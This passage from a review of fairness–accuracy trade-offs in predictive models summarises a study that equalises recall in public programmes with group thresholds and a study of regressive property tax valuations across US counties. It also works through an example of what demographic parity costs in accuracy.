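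They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' recall, the share of each group's cases in need that the programme would reach. Equal recall is the same requirement as equal opportunity, and it allows a programme to select more people from a group with greater need.

Rodolfa and colleagues used post-processing to improve fairness. They trained each model on past data, chose a threshold for each group to equalise recall on later cases, and then tested the thresholds on even later ones. This imitates real use, in which a programme has to set its thresholds before it knows the outcomes.

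Without the adjustment, the models had much higher recall for some groups than for others. In Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment brought the recall ratio close to one, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes. The small size of these changes is better evidence that the adjustment had little effect on precision than their lack of statistical significance, because some programmes had few test periods.

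Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the limited number of places helps to explain the result. People just above and just below the cut-off have similar chances of needing help, so swapping them lowers precision only slightly. If a programme with 500 places gave 50 of them to people with a 50% chance of needing help instead of people with a 55% chance, it would reach two or three fewer people in need, and precision would fall by half a percentage point. The loss could be larger in programmes with more places, or where the model predicts much better for one group than for another.

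These tests used historical records. A field trial in San Jose confirmed that the housing model could predict violations, but Rodolfa and colleagues report no results from using the fairness adjustment in live decisions.

### Property taxes

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied a larger system, in which US counties estimate each home's value and tax the owner in proportion. Their data cover 26 million sales in 2,844 counties between 2018 and 2023. Estimates are accurate if they are close to sale prices, and unfair if they are *regressive*, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's value.

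One of their three measures of regressivity divides the average ratio of estimate to price by the ratio of total estimates to total prices. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The two ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05, and the total estimate is 0.95 times the total price. Dividing 1.05 by 0.95 gives 1.11. Under the assessors' professional standard, anything above 1.03 is regressive.

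Counties with more accurate estimates also tended to have fairer ones. Smith and colleagues then ran two experiments to see what better data would do:

- They compared a simple model that used three facts about each home with one that used every fact available. In 908 of 2,059 counties, both accuracy and fairness changed significantly. Both improved in 907 of those counties.
- They added public census data about the neighbourhood to the counties' existing estimates. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

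The joint gains have a statistical explanation. An assessor with little information gives most homes a value close to the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. More information spreads the estimates out. If models A and B have the same average prediction, and both variance and error are measured on the logarithm of price, then

$$\text{fairness}_B - \text{fairness}_A \;\propto\; (\text{Var}_B - \text{Var}_A) + (\text{MSE}_A - \text{MSE}_B)$$

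where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE its mean squared error. A model whose predictions are both more accurate and more varied must therefore be fairer. One whose predictions are more accurate but less varied may not be.

More accurate home valuations can make property taxes less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly those that hurt wealthier owners.

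Smith and colleagues gave their models more data, so their results do not measure the same thing as a trade-off curve. They acknowledge that conflicts between fairness and accuracy may be more common where assessors already use the best available models. Their labels are also open to dispute, because racial bias can lower the sale price of homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

Some evidence from actual decisions comes from Cook County, which has used a model based on decision trees since 2019. In an evaluation, Christopher Berry, one of the study's authors, credits the county's reforms with cutting taxes by more than $1 billion for owners in the bottom 70% of the housing market.

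### When equal selection rates are the goal

The mathematical results about demographic parity hold despite the findings of both studies of public programmes. A perfectly accurate model would be completely fair by either study's measure but would still violate demographic parity wherever base rates differ.

Suppose a school programme has 50 places. Of 100 students who are older than their classmates, 40 will drop out, and of 100 others, 10 will. A perfect model selects those 50 students and has 100% recall in both groups. Demographic parity would require 25 places for each group, so the programme would miss 15 older students who will drop out and give their places to 15 students who would have stayed. It would be wrong about 30 of the 200 students, or 15%, which is the minimum possible under demographic parity with these base rates, however much data the model has.

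An organisation may still have good reasons to want equal rates. A law or policy may require them, in which case the loss of accuracy is real if the labels are correct, and the organisation has to accept it to comply. The organisation may also believe that its labels reflect past discrimination, in which case some or all of the measured loss may not be real.

The evidence from public programmes applies only indirectly to fair representations. Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted thresholds, and Smith and colleagues added data. Both approaches rely on decision-makers' cooperation, whereas a fair representation should work without it. The crowdfunding data are public, so researchers could encode them with FARE or FNF, give the encoded data to users who care only about precision, and compare the results with those from Rodolfa and colleagues' thresholds.
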